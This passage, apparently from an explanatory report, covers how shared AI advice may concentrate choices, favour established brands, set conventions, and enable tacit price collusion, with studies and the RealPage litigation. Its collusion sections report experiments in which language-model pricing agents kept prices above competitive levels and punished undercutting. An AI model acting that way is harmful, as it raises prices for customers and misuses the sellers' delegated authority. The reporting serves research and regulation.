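In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of downloads, instead of scattered over a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

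False download counts can also influence what people choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Participants in these experiments got no reward for choosing the same songs as each other. They may have used the counts to guess which songs were good, or just listened to the songs near the top of the list. The results show that a visible record of past choices can make early chance differences in popularity last, but not that people were trying to coordinate.

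The eight worlds favoured different songs because their first listeners happened to make different choices. If those listeners had all asked the same assistant, they might have started with the same songs, and the eight worlds would probably have ended up with more similar hits. Those hits would have been easier to predict, but not necessarily better.

### Brands that assistants already know

There is direct evidence that AI assistants favour products that are already popular. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar with 80 questions based on what people in Italy search for, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They collected 19,200 answers, with and without web search, and measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by how often people searched for their names on Google.

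The most popular fifth of the brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, which works out to 28 to 56 percent of all appearances. They would have received 20 percent if all brands had appeared equally often. The models favored these brands when they answered from memory and still did when they searched the web, perhaps because a model can put the brands it already knows into its first search query.

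Popular brands may be popular because they are good, so to isolate the effect of the name, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. That page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting it in a style meant to appeal to AI systems, while keeping the facts the same, hardly helped. A new company thus starts at a disadvantage, because it has not yet left the kind of records from which the models learned the names of established companies.

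This advantage may be large only when the options are otherwise nearly equal. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models choosing among skincare products with identical specifications recommended the well-known brands every time. That dominance disappeared when a competitor's rating was less than a tenth of a star higher. Fame worked as a tie-breaker, much as an eye-catching label does when the payoffs are equal. Claims of authority, including invented clinical evidence, could also end the brands' dominance, and had about the same effect as 0.17 rating points. Monaco and colleagues' rewrites added no new claims, which may be why they had so little effect.

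The loop also requires people to act on the suggestions. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked volunteers' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited, the study compared the following week with that user's earlier weeks.

| Share of users who, within a week, | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation |
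|---|---|---|
| searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| visited a page for the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for brands the assistant mentioned only in passing. Searches for similar brands that the same answer left out rose by only 0.6 points, so a general interest in shopping that week cannot explain most of the effect. However, the recommendations were not randomly assigned, and some users may already have been curious about a brand before the conversation. Both researchers also work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells data on how AI answers affect consumers, and they did not observe purchases.

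An increase of about four points is far too small to move a whole town from one messaging app to another. It could matter more for brands, where each extra customer may leave a review for later assistants to read, but no study described here has followed one brand through the whole loop. Monaco and colleagues show that popularity correlates with recommendations, and Iannelli and Ai show that recommendations correlate with searches. Those searches could plausibly affect a later model's answers, but that step has not been measured.

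### Whether attention on the web is narrowing

In a preliminary analysis, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Search*) found no sign that language models concentrate web traffic, as one might expect if assistants were concentrating people's choices. Among 308 people in the United States who let the researchers record their browsing, visits that followed a question to a language model were no more concentrated on a few websites than visits that followed a search, and were less concentrated by two measures. In a larger panel, people who started using language models went on to visit a larger number of different websites.

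In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the desktop browsing of over a million people in 2022 and 2023. Research on this subject described in UCLA Anderson Review found that after people adopted language models, traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly, but traffic to the smallest sites fell by 41.8 percent. These roughly 4.5 million sites together account for a quarter of all traffic.

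Both findings could be true. People may follow links to many different sites after asking an assistant, while other questions that once sent them to a small site now end with the assistant's answer. If independent reviewers on small sites lose visitors and stop writing, later assistants will have fewer separate opinions to learn from.

Website traffic is also an imperfect guide to what people choose, since ten different websites can all recommend the same headphones. Gholami and colleagues found that even among people who used language models, only about 8 percent of browsing sessions included one, and most of those sessions also included a search engine.

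### Advice and delegation in shopping

A person who receives a sound recommendation still compares the options and can choose badly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of shoppers who pay too much attention to whichever feature stands out. A shopper comparing a premium product with a cheap one may notice the quality difference and buy the premium product. If an assistant instead shows the premium product next to a middling one, the price difference may stand out more. The shopper may then switch to the middling product and lose more in quality than they save, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly. An AI agent that made the choice itself would avoid this mistake.

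However, AI agents have their own biases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose among eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 percent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the agent switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to the top row.

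Habits usually protect a market from sudden changes, because many people keep buying what they bought before. Agents that all run on one model can change their favourite overnight, unless they also remember and repeat their past choices.

### A freight market that pushes back

In the feedback loops described so far, popular options become more popular. In many markets, popularity can also make an option less attractive, because a busy supplier runs out of capacity or raises its prices. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market with both kinds of feedback. Fifty AI agents each had to ship one load a day for thirty days, choosing among twenty trucking companies. Each agent saw the companies' prices, sizes and customer ratings and ranked its three favourites. The load went to the highest-ranked company with room left. Companies raised their prices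 when they had to turn loads away and collected reviews when they completed shipments.

On the first day, before the agents had any history to learn from, their choices were already highly concentrated. In the basic version, where all the agents used a GPT model, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The top three companies received 79 percent of first choices on average. Given the same twenty companies, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. In one run the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established companies, which was a sensible choice, but no single company could carry everyone's freight.

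The market then undid much of the concentration. By the end of the month, the top three companies' share had fallen to 42 percent, compared with 18 percent for random choice. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. Agents that could not book it tried companies with few or no reviews. One very reliable newcomer began with a poor rating from four early reviews, carried 81 loads, and ended the month with a rating close to its true quality. Shippers paid for this correction, because the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight.

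Ezaki and colleagues then changed the rules to find out which feedback mattered. When prices adjusted more slowly, the favourite company's share fell more slowly but ended at about the same level, so capacity limits caused most of the shift to other companies and prices mainly affected its speed. Ratings had no detectable effect on final concentration, whether agents saw live ratings, ratings frozen at their starting values or the companies' true reliability. Ratings could still matter in other settings, because reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation and agents lost nothing by ignoring it.

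Showing how much room each company had left was the only addition that clearly helped. It cut the top three's final share to 29 percent, from an average of 46 percent in a larger set of runs, and doubled the shippers' gains. Mixing agents from the three AI companies had no clear effect, as expected if they share a favourite. Showing how popular each company was also had no clear effect, although visible popularity had made a large difference to the people in Music Lab. The experiment had only five runs of each version, so it could have missed a modest effect.

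The first-day figures are probably close to a worst case, because all fifty agents used the same prompt except for their stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. The simulation also provides little evidence about products like messaging apps, which get better as more people use them, whereas a trucking company fills up and gets worse for its customers. If agents all chose the same app on the first day, capacity and prices would give them no reason to leave.

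### From habit to convention

Someone who buys the same toothpaste for years without caring what the neighbours use has only a habit, so a best-selling brand is not necessarily a convention. In the 1969 book mentioned earlier, David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. All of this must also be common knowledge among them.

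One of Lewis's examples is a phone call that cuts off. One person should call back while the other waits, since if both call they get a busy signal, and if both wait they stay disconnected. A rule that the original caller calls back would solve the problem, and so would a rule that the other person does. Suppose nobody has a rule yet, and an assistant tells everyone who asks that the original caller should call back. The first users follow the rule because of the advice. After it has worked a few times, they follow it because they expect others to, and they no longer need to ask.

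Lewis thought that precedent makes an option stand out, so people repeat what worked last time. An assistant could therefore start a convention that continues without it and that it might no longer be able to change. If a later version advised the person who received the call to ring back, anyone who followed that advice while others kept the old rule would get a busy signal. The shopping agents that changed favourites after an update had no such reason to keep their earlier choice.

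A social norm usually adds to a shared habit the belief that people ought to conform. Someone who expects colleagues to disapprove of late replies has a reason to answer promptly even when a late reply would cause no trouble. If many people in an office ask the same assistant how quickly to answer a message, its advice could affect both when they reply and what they think of colleagues who take longer. Those judgments could affect even colleagues who never use the assistant.

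People can also become more alike without forming a convention. A writer who reads a lot of AI-generated text may pick up its favourite words, just as people pick up expressions from their friends. This is imitation, since readers will understand the text whether or not other writers use the same words. It would become coordination if writers adopted a phrase because they expected readers to rely on it, as when everyone on a team marks urgent messages in the same way. Researchers cannot distinguish imitation from coordination by counting how often a word appears. They would need to know whether people would drop the word if they learned that others had stopped using it.

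### How a minority can overturn a convention

Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. In each round, two players each propose a name for the same thing, and they succeed if the names match. Players use their memory of past rounds to guess what the next partner will say. Nobody sees the whole population, but a name that has succeeded a few times becomes a better guess in later rounds, and eventually one name can spread to everyone. In laboratory experiments, groups of people have arrived at shared names this way.

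Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with language models, which also settled on shared conventions without central coordination. A population could favour one name even when its members, tested individually, showed no preference for it, so testing a single model may not reveal which convention a group will form. When the researchers added a minority of models that always used a different name, that minority could overturn the established convention.

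People have done the same in very similarly designed experiments by Centola and colleagues (2018), which Ashery and colleagues cite. Those experiments support a tipping point of about 25 percent. This may seem low, since the tipping threshold for two equally good names is one-half.

Limited memory can explain the difference. Suppose each ordinary player remembers only their last three partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 25 percent of the population is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, an ordinary player has about a 16 percent chance of having met at least two committed players among the last three. Those who have switch, which raises the new name's share to 37 percent. This makes meeting two or more of its users more likely, so the share grows to 48 percent, then 60, and eventually everyone uses the new name.

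With a committed minority of 10 percent, the same process stops when about 17 percent use the new name. In general, if *c* is the committed share and *p* the share using the new name, the next share is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³),

where the second bracket is the probability that at least two of three partners used the new name. The process reaches the whole population if *c* is greater than one-ninth. Players who remember more partners are harder to mislead by a chance run of meetings, so the tipping point rises towards one-half as memory gets longer.

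Estimates of the tipping point vary even more outside the laboratory, so there is no single percentage that an assistant would have to reach. Ashery and colleagues cite studies that put it at 30 to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3 percent set off large linguistic and social changes.

Players in a committed minority keep using the new name however often it fails, whereas an assistant's user who reaches nobody on a new app will probably go back to the old one. But an assistant that gives the same advice every time can persuade some of these users to try again and send new people to replace those who leave. If this kept 21 percent of the messaging town on A from week to week, the share the assistant moved in Case 1, that would be just short of the tipping point in the human experiments and well above the tipping point for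 players who remember only three partners.

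## Shared pricing advice and collusion

Three shops that sell the same product would all earn more at a high price than at a low one, but each would earn most by slightly undercutting the other two. A price is collusive when sellers keep it above the competitive level by not undercutting one another. If they competed only once, advice not to undercut would fail for the same reason as advice to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Sellers who compete every day can respond to each other's past prices, which makes high prices possible but leaves the sellers with a lot to coordinate.

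### What colluding sellers have to coordinate

*Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) uses a simple market in which three sellers each choose a whole-number price from 1 to 10 in every round. Thirty simulated buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for all three to charge 1 and earn 10 each. If all three charged 10, each would earn 100, but a seller who switched to 9 would get all thirty buyers and earn 270.

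Now suppose that after each round there is a 95 percent chance of another. Money from the next round is then worth 0.95 times as much as money now, and this number is called the discount factor. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round when all three keep to a common price, *D* the profit from undercutting it, and *N* the profit at the competitive price. If the sellers expect any undercutting to lead to the competitive price forever, they do best to keep to the common price when the discount factor is at least

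(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

For a price of 10 this is 170/260, or about 0.65, and it is less for every lower price. Every common price from 1 to 10 can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The sellers also need the same idea of how to respond to undercutting, including how far to cut prices and when to raise them again. If one seller thinks a price war is over and the others don't, that seller loses all its customers.

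Competition law forbids sellers to agree on prices. They may still collude tacitly, keeping prices high without an agreement, and a focal point can help them do it. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003), the economists Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found an example in the US credit card market of the 1980s, when many states capped the interest rate that banks could charge. A cap above the competitive rate should have no effect, because competition already keeps rates below it, but it also gives every bank in the state the same conspicuous number to coordinate on.

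Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to estimate which banks charged the maximum because the cap kept them from charging more, and which colluded at a cap well above the competitive rate. They concluded that collusion at the caps was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national. The caps were meant to protect borrowers but had apparently made some of them pay more. The conclusion depends on how well the model estimated the competitive rate, which nobody could observe directly.

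### The same recommendation for every seller

A state cap gives sellers a price but no plan for dealing with undercutting. Hunold and Werner tested algorithms that supplied both. Their 162 participants in Düsseldorf played the market game in groups of three. A third of the groups got no advice, and the others saw a recommended price before each round. Advised participants knew that all sellers in their group saw the same recommendation, that they could ignore it, and that the algorithm was designed to increase the sellers' joint profits over time. They did not know its rule, which was a simple formula and not a language model.

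One algorithm recommended 10 until somebody charged a different price. It then recommended 1 for three rounds before returning to 10. Suppose a seller expects the other two to follow every recommendation. Complying earns 100 a round. Undercutting to 9 earns 270 once, followed by three rounds of 10, so the seller gains 170 immediately and then loses 90 in each of the three punishment rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth

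90 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 244,

which is more than 170, so undercutting does not pay. With only two punishment rounds the losses would be worth about 167, and undercutting would just be profitable. The punishment itself is also in each seller's interest, because anyone who charges more than 1 while the others charge 1 sells nothing.

The other algorithm was more lenient, because people in earlier experiments had rarely punished each other as harshly as the theory requires. When sellers charged different prices, it recommended the lowest of those prices for the next round. When they all charged the same price, it recommended 10. If everyone else followed this advice, a seller who undercut to 9 would gain 170 and then lose only 10 in the next round, so following the lenient algorithm is not an equilibrium.

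Both algorithms influenced what people charged. When the recommended price rose by 1, participants raised theirs by about 0.2 to 0.6, and they most often charged exactly the recommended price. But they charged 3.55 less than the recommendation on average when it was 10, and 1.77 more when it was lower. At least one seller ignored the opening recommendation in 86 percent of the advised markets. If the three sellers in each market decided independently, this would mean that about half of sellers complied, since all three complied in only 14 percent of these markets.

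The strict algorithm did not raise the average market price compared with no advice, but it made average prices vary much more across groups, with a variance of 4.85 compared with 0.65 without advice. Prices stayed high after the first punishment in some groups, while sellers in others undercut each other every time the algorithm returned to 10. In an exploratory analysis, Hunold and Werner found that advice lowered prices where participants said they were unlikely to retaliate against unfair treatment, so the algorithm's plan, which depends on punishment, seems to have worked only among people willing to punish.

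The lenient algorithm lowered prices, although its purpose was to raise them. After one seller undercut the others, the next recommendation was usually still high enough to make undercutting profitable again. Many markets ended with every seller charging 1. The algorithm then went back to recommending 10 because the prices matched, but the sellers ignored it.

Hunold and Werner also tried recommending a price of 10 in every round, regardless of what the sellers had done. This resembles an AI assistant that tells every seller to charge the same high price without any information about what happened next. The fixed recommendation did not make prices more collusive either. Sellers may follow real pricing software more closely because it also provides useful information about demand. Hunold and Werner removed that motive to isolate the effect of coordination, and they consider their test conservative.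 By contrast, the collusive advice that Rebholz and colleagues gave to individual firms did lower output.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to use a collusive algorithm. Their 300 participants played in pairs, selling to 60 simulated buyers who would pay up to 4. The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did, responded to undercutting with a price of 1, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1. With two sellers, one round of punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. A seller who undercuts to 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the punishment round, instead of 120 in each.

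Some participants could let this algorithm make all their decisions for a whole game, while others could adopt it as an adviser and override it. Between 45 and 86 percent adopted it, depending on the game and the version, and adoption was higher when they could override it. Adoption fell as participants gained experience. By the last of five games, prices were significantly lower in both groups than among people who had no algorithm. Two copies of the algorithm would have charged 4 forever, but participants overrode its recommendations or undercut rivals who relied on it.

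### Pricing agents without a shared adviser

In the experiments above, people decided whether to follow an algorithm. Firms can also let software set their prices, and two firms' software may then arrive at collusive prices even if the firms share no adviser.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. They used Q-learning algorithms, which try different prices and use the results to estimate the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The algorithms competed in a simulated market with no way to communicate, and they usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts, though nobody had programmed them to. When the researchers made one algorithm cut its price, its rival cut too, and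 both then gradually raised their prices again.

Later research found that this result depends on details such as how the algorithms experiment. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not include the UCB algorithm, 20 ended close to the competitive price. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

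Language models can start from what they learned about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used them as pricing agents that saw their market's history and chose a new price each period. The agents reached prices above the competitive level much faster than Q-learning algorithms do. Changing the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, but did not bring them down to the competitive level.

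These agents all faced rivals set up much like themselves, but real competitors may differ more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied the agents. Most were copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent saw its own past prices, sales and profits but did not know the formula for demand. Patient agents were told to use a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones were told to care only about the current period. Each version of the experiment ran ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

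| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
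| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience or information cut the price increase by half or more. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed its price. That comparison does not show how models from competing companies would behave.

Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of information with an extension of the formula above. If a rival notices undercutting only with probability *ρ*, the discount factor needed for collusion rises to

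(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)).

Sellers who can't see each other's prices have less reason to fear punishment for undercutting, so they must value future profits more for collusion to last. With the payoffs from Hunold and Werner's market, the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.65 when the others always notice a price cut, 0.79 when they notice half the time and 0.95 when they notice one time in ten.

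The figures for more than two sellers understate how much prices rose. Keppo and colleagues compared all their results with the competitive price for two sellers, but their demand formula gives lower competitive prices for larger groups, about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The agents charged 46, 23 and 15 percent more than those prices. Three agents reached the price that maximises their joint profit. Collusion did become harder with five agents, which never settled on a stable price but still charged noticeably more than the competitive price.

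Bichler and colleagues found that the software around a model can affect prices as much as the model does. Agents that saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and chose one price each period could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller got every customer. Other agents saw a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose probabilities for a range of prices. When two such agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

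An agent that saw everything could also sustain high prices against one that could not see its rival's prices. The first agent kept its price high, and the second learned to charge a little less and take most of the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win some of them back. Their prices differed and never settled into a fixed pattern, but customers paid more than the cost of the product. A regulator who looked only for matching prices would miss this. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine how a firm uses a language model as well as the model and its instructions.

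### RealPage

The best-known dispute over shared pricing advice concerns apartment rents in the United States. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations for the rent on their available units. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025), but critics argued that the software helped them charge as much as possible because it drew on confidential data from many landlords.

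The alleged arrangement is hub-and-spoke, with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes, meaning that competitors coordinate through a common partner instead of talking to each other. A hub can suggest a price to each competitor, check whether they charge it and put pressure on those who don't. But contracts with the same hub are not enough to make competitors colluders. They must also have some understanding with one another, for instance that each will use the software because the others will.

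ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage's software was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could resemble a cartel. Renters then brought class actions against the company and about 50 large landlords. According to Multifamily Dive, the Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords had used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

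Most of the cases resolved so far have ended in settlements:

- **The federal case against RealPage.** The company reached a deal with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents, to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned landlords' prices, and to accept a monitor.
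- **The renters' class action.** The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for claims. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The court found the settlements fair and approved them, as Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports from an October filing.
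- **Cases against landlords.** Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay $7 million to groups of states. In July 2026 another large landlord, Willow Bridge, consented to a proposed judgment in the federal case, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) specifies that it is neither evidence nor an admission.

None of these outcomes is a finding that RealPage or the landlords broke the law. A judge who approves a class settlement rules on whether the deal is fair, not on whether the accusations are true. Some claims are still open. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has allowed a group of states to continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

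### Testing whether firms adopted software together

A landlord may buy pricing software simply because it predicts demand better than they can. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, looked for a way to distinguish such a purchase from collusion when there is no record of what the firms said to each other.

The test follows from what the software company can charge. If landlords decide independently whether to buy the software, each will pay at most the profit from using it minus the profit from doing without it. If the company designed the software to inflate rents, users would earn more, but a landlord who didn't buy it would gain even more by undercutting them. Inflated rents would therefore make the software less valuable to each buyer. In Harrington's model, the company does best by keeping the average rent at the competitive level and helping users charge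 more when demand is high and less when it is low.

If landlords agree to adopt the software together, none expects to stay out while the rest join. The software company can then maximise their joint profit, as a cartel manager would, and the average rent rises as more landlords join. In an example using Harrington's formulas, a landlord loses two tenants for each dollar it adds to its own rent and gains one for each dollar added to the others' average rent. Landlords have no costs, and the competitive rent is $1,000.

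| Share of landlords using the software | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' average rent if they adopted independently | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Users' average rent if they adopted together | $1,073 | $1,171 | $1,500 |
| Other landlords' rent if users adopted together | $1,006 | $1,024 | n/a |

Half the landlords can raise rents here because apartments differ and tenants do not all move to the cheapest one. In Hunold and Werner's market, by contrast, a single seller outside the arrangement could have taken every customer by charging less. The other landlords also charge slightly more when their rivals do, so tenants can pay higher rent because of the arrangement even if their own landlord has never used the software.

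Harrington's main test is whether users' average price rises with the share of firms that use the software. Comparing users' prices with non-users' prices is less reliable. If landlords with low costs were more likely to buy the software, for example, users might charge less than others even while colluding. The main test can also mislead if firms with different costs adopt the software at different times, or if demand is unusually high for a period.

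Research on German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which Harrington cites, found the pattern that the test is meant to detect. Adopting pricing software raised profit margins only for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. Calder-Wang and Kim found mixed effects in rental housing. Rents in buildings with pricing software rose more in booms and fell more in downturns, as they would with an efficient tool, but wider use of the software could also raise rents across a market.

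A positive result would be circumstantial evidence, not proof of an agreement. Algorithms that independently learned to collude could also produce higher prices as more firms used them. Harrington adds that other models of the market might not support the test. After starting this research, Harrington began working for a defendant in a lawsuit over hotels' use of a data analytics company. Harrington states that no interested party funded or reviewed the paper.

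The test may be most useful alongside evidence of what firms knew. Harrington discusses *Eturas*, a case about travel agencies that sold through a shared booking system. The system's operator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts, though agencies could still get around it. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the arrangement. They could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing themselves from the arrangement, reporting it or offering other evidence, such as that they regularly gave larger discounts. An agency could thus be liable for staying silent about a suggestion it knew its competitors had also received.

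A software company could also coordinate adoption through its contracts. It might offer to supply the software only if enough competitors bought it too, which Harrington considers equivalent to inviting them to collude. It could do the same more subtly by lowering its fee as more competitors joined. A general AI assistant can reach many sellers without such a contract, since they may already use it for other work. Competitors can therefore more easily share an adviser by coincidence, which makes sharing one weaker evidence of an agreement.

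### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, applies to agreements that restrain trade whether people carry them out in a meeting or through software. According to Morrison Foerster, a Justice Department official advised companies in 2026 to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. This concern about data is consistent with experiments by Keppo and colleagues, in which collusion weakened when only one agent could see its rival's past prices. Advice that sellers are free to ignore can also be a problem. Hunold and Werner mention a case in which New Jersey hotels argued that their recommendations were non-binding, and US enforcers replied that even non-binding recommendations can make collusion easier.

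Some states have added rules about pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Greenberg Traurig, it separately prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price recommended by such an algorithm, but doesn't define coercion. The law is also meant to make it easier for some conspiracy claims to survive the early stage of a lawsuit.

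New York and Connecticut have focused on housing. New York prohibits owners from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function", with fines of up to $1 million for a business, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has since blocked part of that law, which raises a constitutional question about such rules. Connecticut bars certain rent-setting software under its antitrust law.

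California's definition could include an AI assistant. Lathrop GPM quotes it as covering any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or otherwise influence a price. An assistant that looks up local rents and suggests a figure to two competing landlords might meet that description. But under the two prohibitions above, the landlords would not break the law by asking the same assistant unless there was also a conspiracy or coercion.

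The case of separate AI agents is less clear. Two shops might each rent a language model from the same company, give it ordinary instructions to maximise profit, and end up with prices like those of Keppo and colleagues' patient agents. Their customers would pay more, even though the owners had never agreed on anything and might not know they used the same model. A court would first have to decide whether two separately configured agents count as one common algorithm, and then whether there was any agreement. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so the companies that supply or configure them could use such instructions to reduce the risk before any court rules.

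## Negotiation and the terms people expect

Competing sellers all gain from a higher price, but a seller and a buyer want different prices. They still have a coordination problem, because both lose if they fail to agree. Suppose a seller will accept 80 or more for a desk and a buyer will pay 120 or less. A buyer who is sure that the seller will insist on 110 does best to pay it, gaining 10 instead of nothing. Likewise, a seller who is sure that the buyer will pay no more than 90 does best to accept 90, and also gains 10. Any price from 80 to 120 can be an equilibrium, as long as each side expects the other to insist on it.

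### Equal splits, round numbers and precedents

Schelling thought that bargainers settle on terms much as friends settle on a meeting place, by looking for something that stands out, such as an equal split, a round number or the terms of an earlier deal. Two armies may both halt at a river without negotiating, even if this leaves one of them with less land. The commander who gets less stops there because the other side expects it. Schelling argued that a rational player can "accept the lesser share if the clue points that way".

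*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Any division can be an equilibrium, but the most common offer is often half, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. The equal split may be a focal point, but people may also choose it because they think it is fair.

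In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether an uneven deal of cards would draw people away from an equal split. Two players held four aces between them, worth £10 if pooled. Each demanded a sum, and both got what they asked for if the demands came to £10 or less. When each player held two aces, 95 percent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, only about half of the players in each position did. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50. Among those with three aces, 12 percent asked for £7.50 and twice as many asked for £6, a round number between an equal share and a share proportional to their aces.

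People who want equality must decide what to equalise. Alvin Roth and colleagues had pairs of players divide 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes differed in value. Pairs usually split the points equally when each player knew only their own prize. When both players knew both prizes, they often equalised their expected winnings instead. Flatmates face a similar choice between paying equal rent and paying by room size. If an assistant mentioned only one of these rules to all the flatmates, they might agree on that one.

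### When a focal point favours one side

Schelling's claim that people will accept the lesser share was too optimistic for simple labels. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between options called X and Y. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76 percent of players chose X, so 64 percent of random pairs would match.

In another version, X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y reversed the amounts. Only 52 percent chose X, and 38 percent of pairs would match, fewer than if everyone had tossed a coin. If each role had the same number of players, these figures imply that about a quarter of the players favoured by X chose it, compared with about three-quarters of the others. Many players seem to have politely chosen the option that was better for their partner. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players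 chose the option that was better for themselves, and 46 or 47 percent of pairs would match.

Focal points worked better when the game looked more like real bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed two players a grid with each player's base and discs worth money. The players claimed discs without communicating, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each disc was closer to one player's base, and in others each disc was equally far from both bases. The table gives the share of the available money that players would earn on average in the two-disc games.

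| Values of the discs | One disc closer to each player | No difference in distance |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

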